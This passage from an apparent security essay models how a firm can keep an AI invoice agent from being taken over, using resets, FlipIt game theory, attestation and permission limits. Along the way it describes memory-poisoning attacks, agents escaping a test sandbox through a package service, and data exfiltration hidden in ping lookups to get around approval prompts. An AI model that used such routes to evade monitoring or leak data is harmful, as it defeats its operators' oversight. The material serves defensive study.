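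Where monitoring is good, a long clean record is therefore some evidence of security, but it only supports an estimate of last year's risk. If the new $50,000 limit attracts better attackers and *h* rises to 1%, then a month later the probability of takeover will be about 4%, even with *s* at 20% and no matter how many clean years came before.

### Resetting without waiting for suspicion

The firm can also restore the agent's state, memory and credentials from a trusted copy on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong. If every reset works, *p* returns to zero each time. With *h* at 1% and resets every ten days, the probability of takeover never exceeds 9.6% and averages 5.3%, even if *s* is zero. That assurance depends on when the agent was last reset, not on how long its record has been clean.

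Resets add most where detection is worst. With *s* at 20%, a reset every ten days lowers the peak only from 4.0% to 3.6%.

A firm could instead reset the agent when the evidence becomes worrying. Hammar and Stadler (2024) study this approach in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, for groups of servers that run the same service. Their calculation extends the daily model to allow for crashes, software updates and individually inconclusive security alerts. For example, if the probability of takeover is 4%, an alert that is five times as likely from a taken-over server raises it to about 17%. Under fairly mild conditions, they prove that the optimal policy is to restore a server whenever this probability passes a threshold. The threshold rises as the next scheduled reset approaches, because that reset will soon end any takeover anyway.

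They tested this against ten kinds of intrusion. The service could work correctly only when few enough of its servers were compromised or crashed. With three servers at the start and no recovery, it met that condition 8% of the time. Restoring servers every 15 minutes raised that to 97%, and recovery began about six minutes after an intrusion on average. Letting alerts trigger resets as well raised it to 99% and cut the average delay to about a minute and a half.

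These attackers guessed passwords and used known software flaws, which set off alerts. A sentence in the invoice agent's memory sets off no alerts, so the firm would have to rely on scheduled resets. Hammar and Stadler also warn that an attacker could flood their system with false alerts to cause needless resets.

### FlipIt

How often to reset depends on the resources a reset uses and on how the attacker responds. In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues treat this as a game between a defender and an attacker who both want to control something, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control by making a move, which uses resources. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving.

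A player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves. The cost of a move is measured in time, so a cost of 1 means that a move is worth one day of control. In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves α₀ times a day at cost *k*₀, and the attacker moves α₁ times a day at cost *k*₁. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker strikes in a fraction α₁/α₀ of the gaps between resets and on average holds control for half of that gap. The payoffs are

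defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − *k*₀α₀

attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − *k*₁α₁.

The game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only their own rate. If a move takes fewer resources for the defender than for the attacker, this happens at α₀ = 1/(2*k*₁) and α₁ = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²).

Suppose a reset costs 1 and a takeover costs 10. In equilibrium, the defender resets every 20 days and the attacker strikes every 200. The attacker controls the system 5% of the time and spends exactly what that control is worth, so its net payoff is zero. The defender has control the other 95% of the time and spends 0.05 on resets, for a net payoff of 0.9. If attacks stopped altogether, the defender would save money by resetting less often, and attacking would become profitable again.

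A defender who commits to resetting slightly more often than every 20 days can do better. Each takeover then gives the attacker less than ten days of control on average but uses resources worth ten days of control, so the attacker does best by never attacking. The defender's payoff rises to just under 0.95. This works only if attackers know how often the resets happen, so a firm has a reason to publicise their frequency.

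*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, gives the example of a company whose 10,000 keys open employees' documents. An attacker can steal them all for $10,000 and earn $4 a year from each key while it works, so the theft takes three months to pay for itself. If the company replaces every key slightly more often than every three months, at $1 each, the attack loses money. The company pays about $4 a year per key to avoid a loss that the paper puts at $200 a year.

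### Why fixed timing fails

Regular resets work badly against an attacker who learns the schedule. Someone with a stolen password, for example, can tell when it has changed because it stops working. After seeing this once or twice, the attacker can strike just after every reset and keep control almost all the time. With the costs above and a reset every 20 days, the attacker's payoff rises from zero to 0.5 and the defender's falls to −0.05, since the resets achieve nothing but still have a cost. Bowers and colleagues criticise the common rule of changing passwords every 90 days for this reason.

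The defender can respond by resetting more than once every ten days, so that even a perfectly timed attack is not worth the effort. If resetting that often is too burdensome, van Dijk and colleagues suggest random timing. Suppose the gaps between resets still average 20 days but follow an exponential distribution. The next reset is then always 20 days away on average, however long ago the last one was, so knowing the date of the last reset doesn't help the attacker. The attacker's best plan is to strike about every 34 days, which gives control 48% of the time instead of nearly 100%.

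Some random schedules can be wasteful, because two resets may fall on consecutive days. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, waiting a fixed time after each reset before starting the random wait raised the defender's payoff by 15% to 140%, depending on the costs.

### How well the game fits an invoice agent

Software can restore an agent from a stored copy in minutes, so resets, which are the firm's moves in FlipIt, should cost little money. FlipIt also fits an attacker who profits from staying in control. Suppose a competitor would pay $100 a day for access to the firm's contracts, and a takeover costs the $12,500 estimated earlier. The attacker would need 125 days of control to break even, but weekly resets would allow at most seven days per takeover.

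The game is a much poorer model of fast theft. A thief who gets the agent to pay a $49,000 invoice needs control for only a few seconds, and resetting the agent that evening doesn't recover the money. Van Dijk and colleagues limit their model to attackers who want to keep control rather than complete a single mission.

A bigger problem is that a repeat attack may take far less effort than the first. Finding an email that fools the agent might take 100 hours, but sending it again after a reset takes seconds. If a repeat attack costs 0.1 and a reset still costs 1, the earlier positions are reversed. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes every two days, the firm resets every 20, and the attacker is in control 95% of the time. Resetting an agent without fixing the weakness that let the attacker in can therefore achieve very little.

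The flashing light is a reason to keep the memory that each reset removes. If the firm compares that memory with the trusted copy, it may find the planted instruction and learn how the attack worked. The firm could also inspect the memory without resetting it. *PoolFlip* (2025) describes a variant of the game with a third move, "check", which reveals who controls a resource without changing who controls it. Neither kind of inspection helps if the person or program doing it doesn't recognise the instruction as hostile.

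### What a reset has to cover

Restarting an agent does not fully reset it if its memory carries over. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that an injection usually ends with the session if the agent has no lasting memory. An agent that starts each invoice with no notes is therefore reset every time. Lasting memory removes this protection. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package altered both the memory files of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a script that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes survived new sessions and reboots, and affected all of the user's projects.

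Ordinary use doesn't reliably remove malicious memories either. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers planted entries in agents' memories and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation. The attack still succeeded at a high rate, even though the agents merged, updated and deleted memories during those rounds. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening, summarising and ranking memories do not reliably remove malicious instructions, and that the agent can still seem useful on normal tasks.

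Current models are vulnerable as well. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to make assistants store false memories about their users. They succeeded up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5. When an assistant later retrieved one of these memories, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

The firm may hesitate to wipe the invoice agent's memory, because the memory also records which suppliers send duplicate invoices. It could keep a list of facts that staff have checked and restore only those. The trusted copy has to be older than the takeover, or at least contain nothing left by it. A copy made in the tenth month would restore the instruction from the ninth month after every reset.

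Some takeovers survive a perfect restoration of the agent's files. If the model's weights contain a backdoor, the reset reinstalls it. An attacker who has copied the agent's login details can keep using them until the firm issues new ones. If the agent changed a supplier's bank details in the payment system, they will stay changed.

Even a small gap in what resets cover matters over time. Suppose *h* is 1%, and three in ten takeovers persist somewhere the reset doesn't reach and never show in the record. The daily risk of a takeover that resets won't remove is then 0.3%. If the firm resets the agent every ten days, the probability that someone controls it after a year is about two-thirds.

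### Checking software and settings

Resetting an agent removes a takeover but doesn't show whether there was one. Attestation checks an agent from outside against what the firm authorised, and can cover its settings and actions as well as its software. It can reveal a changed model or tool before the agent has done anything wrong, so an adversary can't defeat it just by making the agent behave well.

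In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built an integrity check for agents that work across organisations. Before the agent's model runs, their software compares the model and its tool with the approved ones. It also computes a hash of the agent's standing instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If anything differs, the software refuses the request.

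They simulated 14 kinds of attack on agents running five older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and added their defences one at a time. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

| Attack | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
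| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model is the best argument for attestation, because the replacement did its job and nobody could have noticed the change from its behaviour. Attestation's main gap is injection, shown in the last row. An injection arrives in the material the agent reads and leaves the model, tools and instructions as the firm approved them.

The check would also miss planted memories, because it doesn't cover memory. Extending it would be difficult, since an agent's memory is supposed to change, so the firm has no fixed version to compare it with. *Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each memory came from, which would at least let the firm find every entry that came from a stranger's email.

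A match shows only that the software is what the firm approved. If the firm approved a backdoored model, that model will pass every time. The check must also be strict enough to detect small changes to the code. In the simulation, Nguyen and Husain identified the tool by its module and function name. The harmful update to the email add-on postmark-mcp changed a single line, and a check that looks only at names could miss a change like that, while a hash of the code would catch it.

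The measurement also has to be honest. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the machine that runs the agent sends the report, so an attacker who controls that machine can send a false one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. Some processors have a protected area whose hardware can prove which program is running there, even to someone who can't inspect the machine. The firm then has to trust the hardware instead of the machine's operator.

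Passing an attestation check is evidence only against takeovers that would alter something the check covers. Suppose the probability of takeover is 10%, and the check covers something that 40% of takeovers would alter. Passing lowers the probability to 6.3%. Repeating the check an hour later adds almost no evidence, because the remaining takeovers would pass every time.

### Checking actions against a boundary

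*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposed attesting what an agent does in high-performance computing, where many researchers share one large cluster. An agent there has all the permissions of the person who started it, so a hijacked agent still passes every access check.

The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile of what its task requires: which files it may read, which outside addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A small program in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file accesses, connections and commands. Every second, AEGIS sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, pause the job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

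On a real machine, AEGIS was tested three times against each of four kinds of attack and detected every one, after half a second on average. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine. That is very little of a research dataset, but 50 bytes is enough for a password. In a separate controlled comparison, three simpler defences each caught two of the four attacks, and one that analysed each agent separately caught none. It failed partly because, in one attack, one agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out, so each looked innocent on its own.

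The evidence is still limited. Li and colleagues chose the attacks themselves and did not report testing the profile against anyone trying to evade it. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but that result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 7% per action, which would be unworkable for an agent that takes thousands of actions.

AEGIS relies on a well-written profile and on an uncompromised kernel, recording program and job scheduler. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the profile fails to forbid doesn't count as a violation. For the invoice agent, a profile could easily forbid contact with an unknown server, which would expose the theft of contracts. But if the agent may pay any account in the supplier list, the profile would allow a $4,200 payment to a thief who has got into that list. A dormant takeover also violates nothing until the adversary acts.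 In the daily model, attesting actions raises *s* for takeovers that violate the profile and leaves it unchanged for the others.

### Limiting what a taken-over agent can do

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do without establishing who controls it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and putting a separate program between it and everything it can affect. This program should check every request against fixed rules, and the agent should have only the permissions its task needs. The protection depends on the rules being right, the program working, and no request being able to bypass it.

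Nguyen and Husain measured two rules of this kind. One stopped agents from changing another organisation's records, and increased the failure rate of attacks that attempted this from 16% to 71%. The other refused to process a transaction twice, and increased the failure rate of duplicate-transaction attacks from 15% to 75%. Neither rule stopped every attack, because each applied only to requests of a particular form. For example, the duplicate rule looked for a transaction number, which some models left out. The agents succeeded at 91% of ordinary tasks without any of the defences and 92% with all of them.

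Requests can also take an unexpected route. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their test environment blocked direct internet connections but let them download software through a shared package service. That service could make outside requests for them, and they used it to get out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a smaller example from Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out but allowed "ping", a command for testing connections, without approval. An attacker could hide a stolen key in the name of the server to be pinged, and the key would leave the machine when the computer looked up that name.

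Information-flow control adds rules about where data may go after the agent has read it. The firm's software could label contracts "confidential" and emails from strangers "untrusted". Rules could then stop confidential data from going to outside addresses and stop untrusted text from setting a supplier's bank details. But a language model mixes everything it reads. If the agent reads a contract and a stranger's email, the software has to assume that the agent's next output contains both, and label it both confidential and untrusted. Before long every output carries every label, and the rules stop the agent from doing its job.

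The usual remedy is to allow specific exceptions. The telephone call to the supplier could be one, so that an account number from an email stays untrusted until the supplier confirms it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem and reports no measurements of how well such rules work for agents.

Money is easier to control than information because payment software can add up the amounts. Suppose the software limits the agent to $10,000 in any seven days, and suppliers complain about missing payments after 45 days. A thief with complete control of the agent could take about $70,000 before the first complaint. That maximum is the same whether the probability of takeover is 1% or 50%.

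A cap reduces how much evidence the director needs, though it isn't evidence that the agent is secure. In the earlier example, the director needed a Bayes factor of 100, but no clean record could provide more than 20. If a cap on total payments cuts the cost of wrongly trusting the agent to a tenth, a factor of 10 is enough.
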